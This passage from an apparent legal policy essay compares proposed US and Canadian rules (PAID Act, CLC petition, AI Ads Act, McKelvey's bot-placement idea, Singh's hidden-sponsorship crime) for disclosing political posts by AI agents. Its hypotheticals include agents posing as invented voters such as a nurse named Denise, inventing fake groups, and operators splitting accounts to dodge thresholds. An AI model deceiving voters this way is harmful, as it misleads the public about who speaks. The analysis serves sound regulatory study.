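The bill's sponsors knew that influence campaigns also use unpaid posts, but argued that ads matter even to those campaigns because operators use them to test messages and recruit followers. This argument is less convincing for an agent, which can test messages for free by posting them and reading the replies. The sponsors left the problem of free political ads for later. The bill would have directed the FEC's chair to look for ways to make them more transparent.

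Senator Adam Schiff's bill on influencers, the U.S. Senate's *Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act* (PAID Act, 2026), would drop the requirement that the money go to a platform. If a political committee spends money on a "communication by a person to post content" online, the post would have to name the committee. The bill covers both text and video, sets no minimum payment or number of followers, and applies even if the post doesn't ask for votes.

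If the PAC in the first case hired a contractor to run the agent, every post would need the PAC's name. The bill probably also covers an agent run by the PAC's own staff, though the wording is less clear. It makes exceptions for the committee's own website and for employees who post on their own accounts when staff time is the only cost. Those exceptions would be unnecessary if the bill applied only to paying outsiders to post, and accounts in invented names fit neither of them. The PAC could still argue that the bill is limited to such payments, because it requires the committee to notify "the person to whom the disbursement is made", and the AI company that receives the money doesn't post anything. Adding a sentence on accounts run by software would remove the doubt.

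The PAID Act wouldn't cover the standing example or the restaurant, because neither involves a political committee. It might not cover Chorus's payments to influencers either, since Chorus is a nonprofit. The DISCLOSE Act of 2026 could cover those payments. According to the Office of Senator Whitehouse (2026), it would treat payments to influencers for promoting or opposing a candidate as political spending that the payer must disclose. An individual who pays no influencers would still have no new duty.

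*Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers* (Tani, 2026) reports that Schiff introduced the PAID Act after Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California spent heavily on influencers. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill had not received a vote by August. The bill would apply from 1 January 2027 even if the FEC had written no rules, which makes sense because the agency lacks a quorum. But the current Congress ends two days later, and any bill still pending then will expire.

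### "Created or promoted for a fee"

The Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) has the broadest wording. The group asked the FEC to require disclaimers on online political messages "created or promoted for a fee", whoever receives the money.

The petition cites a video from Pennsylvania's 2022 Senate race. John Fetterman's campaign paid Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi, a former reality television star, to tease his opponent, Mehmet Oz, about moving from New Jersey, and the video didn't mention the payment. The petition also argues that disclosure reports can't replace a notice on the post. In 2024 the Biden–Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to an agency that offers influencer marketing, but the agency doesn't appear to publish a list of the influencers it works with.

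The petition is about influencers, but its wording could also cover an agent. The PAC and the operator in the standing example both pay an AI company to create posts. Because those posts are express advocacy, even an individual would need a disclaimer. It is less certain that the wording would cover the restaurant's post, since the owner could argue that the subscription wasn't meant to finance a political message.

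The same words could apply to someone who pays for a chatbot and asks it to improve a post ending "Vote for Marsh". The Campaign Legal Center suggests the FEC could protect small creators with a monetary threshold. That would work for influencers, some of whom earn thousands of dollars from political posts, but not as well for agents, because a threshold high enough to exempt someone with a $20 monthly chatbot subscription might also exempt an operator who spends $60.

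The change would also affect the coordination test, which uses the same definition. If the PAC planned its agent's posts with Marsh's campaign, the posts could become coordinated communications, and their cost could count as an illegal or reportable contribution. Individuals could also lose part of the internet exemption, because it doesn't cover most payments for public communications.

Critics of influencer disclaimers say they would discourage debate in what is now effectively the public square, according to The New York Sun's *FEC Seeks Rules Reining in Social Media Influencers Peddling Candidates*. The Campaign Legal Center replies that many influencers are experienced businesspeople who have lawyers and already label commercial endorsements. It also points to Texas, where the state ethics commission voted 7–0 in 2024 to require disclosure after a company run by allies of the state's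 attorney general, Ken Paxton, secretly paid influencers to defend him. This is a good reply for professional influencers, but it doesn't help the chatbot subscriber.

Weber would replace the payment test with the "material connection" test that the Federal Trade Commission applies to brand endorsements. Gifts, perks and special access would count as well as cash, and an attack on an opponent would count as an endorsement. A contractor who runs an agent for a PAC clearly has such a connection, and the PAC's own staff presumably do too. The operator in the running example has no material connection to anyone. If Marsh's campaign gave the operator free access to an AI model, that would create one, but a test based only on cash would not count it.

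Deciding what counts as a connection is difficult because volunteers often get T-shirts, food or a photograph with the candidate. Weber responds that the FEC wouldn't have to invent a test, because the trade commission has used one for years. The commission's experience would help with ordinary perks, but the FEC would still have to decide how much access to a candidate is worth disclosing.

### Bills about AI

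The AI Ads Act, now before the U.S. Congress, contains no disclosure rule and applies to more than ads. FECA currently bans damaging impersonation by candidates and their agents. The bill would extend that ban to everyone and remove the requirement that the impersonation be damaging. It would also ban falsely claiming to speak for a "real or fictitious" political committee or organisation, and it would cover text as well as video.

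An agent that posts as an imaginary nurse called Denise wouldn't break this rule, because Denise is presented as a person, not an organisation. If it posted on behalf of "Nurses for Marsh", a group that doesn't exist, the PAC or the individual operator could be liable. Either could avoid the rule by telling the agent to pose only as individuals. The rule applies only to people who act "fraudulently", so an operator who didn't know that the agent had invented a group would have a defence. The restaurant owner would not be liable.

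Tani doubts that rules on AI content will last, because AI may become so common in creative work that nobody can usefully separate human work from AI work. This matters little for the AI Ads Act, which would ban the false claim however someone made it. Anonymous campaigning is a bigger problem for the bill. Margaret McIntyre signed some of her leaflets "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". If someone did the same in a federal race, a prosecutor might call that a fictitious organisation. A court could protect such a person by holding that an informal signature isn't fraudulent.

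The U.S. Senate's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024) was a labelling bill that covered only AI-made images, audio and video, so it would not have applied to the text posts in any of the three cases. For audio and video, the suggested label would have disclosed the use of AI and, unlike most AI labels, named whoever paid.

The bill originally applied whether or not anyone paid for the message, so it might have covered a video that an agent posted for free. A Senate committee rewrote it to apply only when someone "makes a disbursement for the purpose of financing" the message. An operator might still have had to label a video, because the cost of making it might count as financing, but the new wording gave operators an argument for leaving the label off. The bill expired at the end of that Congress.

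Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that supported the bill, argued that AI lets any user create election disinformation more cheaply and on a larger scale. That argument applies at least as well to text, which the bill left out. A related bill, the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (LegiScan, 2025), has been in committee since March 2025. Its predecessor would have banned some deceptive audio and visual content but also left out text.

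### Telling voters that they are dealing with software

A rule triggered by automation could cover posts that nobody paid for. The bipartisan AI Labeling Act, which the Office of Senator Warner (2026) announced in June, would require labels on AI-generated audio, video and images. Its sponsors also want people to know when they are talking to an AI chatbot. That part might apply when an agent replies to a voter, if an invented social media user like Denise counts as a chatbot. The voter would then learn that Denise was software, but not who was running her.

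Schneier and Sanders, in *Who's accountable for AI usage in digital campaign ads?*, argue that disclosure would do the most good in conversations. They would require campaigns to tell voters when they are dealing with interactive AI. In their view, a conversation with a candidate's bot can be useful if the voter knows what it is and can trust its answers. They think bills that focus on AI-made images miss the underlying problem of how campaigns distribute misleading content.

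Schneier and Sanders's rule would cover a campaign's agent and perhaps a PAC's, but only when the agent talks to people. The rule wouldn't clearly cover an individual's agent. They would put the Federal Communications Commission in charge of it, although the agency has little authority over websites and apps. They accept that Congress would have to extend the agency's powers.

*Regulating Artificial Elections* (Barclay, 2025) proposes combining mandatory labels on AI-made political content with tools that platforms would provide. The proposal is modeled on AdChoices, the advertising industry's small icon that people can click to find out why they are seeing an online ad. If the rule included text, it would cover all three cases. Readers of the restaurant's post, for example, would learn that it wasn't the owner's opinion. But while an advertising network knows which ads it has placed, a platform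 would have to detect AI-written text in free posts or rely on operators to disclose it, which the operators most worth finding would be least likely to do.

A rule could address Tani's doubt about separating AI's work from people's by depending on who publishes a post instead of who writes it. It would require a label when an agent posts without anyone's approval, but not when a person posts a chatbot's draft. An operator could try to get around this by approving 2,000 posts a day without reading them.

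### Making platforms and AI companies keep records

Wood and Ravel (2018), in *Fool Me Once*, would require platforms to archive political ads and information about the audiences advertisers targeted. Opponents could then find and answer misleading ads that never appeared in their own feeds. The article describes how bots and fake accounts spread propaganda, and notes that people spend money on salaries and production as well as placement. But the archive would cover only ads and posts with paid distribution, so it would exclude all three cases.

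Hacking But Legal credits the Harvard Law Review with working out how a disclaimer rule might cover sockpuppets, fake accounts that someone else controls. The journal's 2023 comment, *FEC Updates Online Ad Disclaimer Rules*, doesn't make that proposal. It says only that paid speech by trolls and foreign bots escapes FEC oversight. Its remedies concern ads and include a public database much like the one Wood and Ravel want.

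Such databases have a legal problem because, in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled against a Maryland law that made online platforms disclose facts about the political ads they published. The Harvard comment suggests that a federal law could fare better in court if Congress explained how each requirement informs voters or fights corruption. An archive of agents' unpaid posts would be harder to defend than an archive of ads, because the platform has no buyer to ask for the sponsor's name.

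Representative Seth Magaziner's AI Advertising Disclosure Act would require AI companies to reveal when a "paid commercial arrangement" influences a chatbot's answers, according to his office's *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026). If a PAC paid a company to make its chatbot favour Marsh, the bill might apply, depending on whether Congress meant "commercial" to include politics. It wouldn't apply to posts that a customer's agent publishes elsewhere.

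### Treating bots as a cost of placement

Canadian regulators, like American ones, generally ignore posts that cost nothing to place. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Fenwick McKelvey, a communications scholar, suggested that when someone pays for a bot to amplify a message, regulators should count the payment as a placement cost and the message as advertising.

McKelvey was concerned with bots that make a view look more popular than it is, and both the PAC's agent and the standing example fit that description. On this approach, the $60 would count as buying 40 apparent supporters as well as some writing, so the operator would have to disclose it. The restaurant owner wasn't paying to amplify anything political. But an operator who ran a free model on a laptop would have paid almost nothing, and regulators would have to decide how much of an ordinary AI subscription counts as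 placement.

McKelvey also suggested a registry for companies that amplify messages on a large scale, modelled on Canada's registry for calls to voters. Companies would register themselves, not each bot. This would spare ordinary users the paperwork and could cover a firm that runs hundreds of accounts for a PAC, but it would probably miss one person working at home.

A rule based on the number of accounts would fit the standing example better than any rule based on payment. Congress could, for example, require anyone who uses software to campaign as ten or more invented people to put a real name on the posts. The rule would cover the PAC and the individual operator, but not the restaurant or someone with a single anonymous account. None of the bills described here takes this approach. Operators could respond by running nine accounts each, and platforms would have to work out which accounts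 had the same operator. Still, an operator with nine accounts would create a much weaker impression of popular support.

### A crime of hidden sponsorship

Jackie Singh, the technologist who writes Hacking But Legal, would keep disclosure rules for ordinary cases and add a federal crime for the worst ones. Prosecutors would have to prove all of the following:

- someone paid for the message
- the defendant knowingly hid the sponsor, so that the message looked independent
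- the message contained a false statement of fact that made it more persuasive
- the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true
- the message concerned an election, a foreign interference operation or a legally defined emergency.

The PAC could commit this crime if its staff told the agent to invent a nurse who claimed that Marsh had saved her hospital. Posts that said only "Vote for Marsh" wouldn't count, because they would contain no false fact. The operator in the standing example is probably outside the law even if the agent lies, because Singh wants to expose people who speak for a hidden paymaster, and this operator speaks for nobody else. Singh says the law wouldn't cover the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones for the same reason.

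The proposal's definition of knowledge would be useful in any law on agents. A defendant would count as knowing something if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. An operator who strongly suspected that the agent was lying about its identity couldn't escape liability by refusing to read the posts. Carelessness alone wouldn't be enough, which protects the restaurant owner.

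Singh accepts that the crime would apply to few cases. Most hidden sponsorship involves no provable lie, and Singh would deal with it through civil penalties enforced by an agency that still has a quorum. Those penalties would matter more for agents than the crime would, but they would still depend on finding a payment.

### The proposals compared

The table assumes that the agent publishes only text and that nobody pays a platform to promote it.

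| Proposal | Trigger | PAC's agent | Standing example | Restaurant's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Ads Act | Paid online ads | Only if the FEC counted model fees | Only if the FEC counted model fees | No |
| PAID Act | A committee pays for a post | Yes with a contractor, probably with staff | No | No |
| DISCLOSE Act | Payments to influencers | Only if a hired operator counts as an influencer | No | No |
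| Campaign Legal Center petition | A fee to create or promote a post | Yes, on a literal reading | Yes, unless a threshold exempts it | Unclear |
| Weber | A material connection to a campaign or political group | Probably | No | No |
| AI Ads Act | Falsely claiming to speak for a candidate, party or organisation | Only if it poses as one of these | Only if it poses as one of these | No |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act | AI-made images, audio or video | No | No | No |
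| AI Labeling Act | AI-made media and chatbot conversations | Perhaps when it replies to people | Perhaps when it replies to people | Perhaps when it replies to people |
| Schneier and Sanders | Campaigns' use of interactive AI | Perhaps when it replies to people | Probably not | No |
| Barclay | AI-made political content | AI label, if text counts | AI label, if text counts | AI label, if text counts |
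| Wood and Ravel | Paid distribution | No | No | No |
| McKelvey | Paying for bots to amplify a message | Yes | Probably | No |
| Hacking But Legal | Hidden sponsorship plus a knowing or reckless falsehood | Only if it spreads such falsehoods | Probably not | No |
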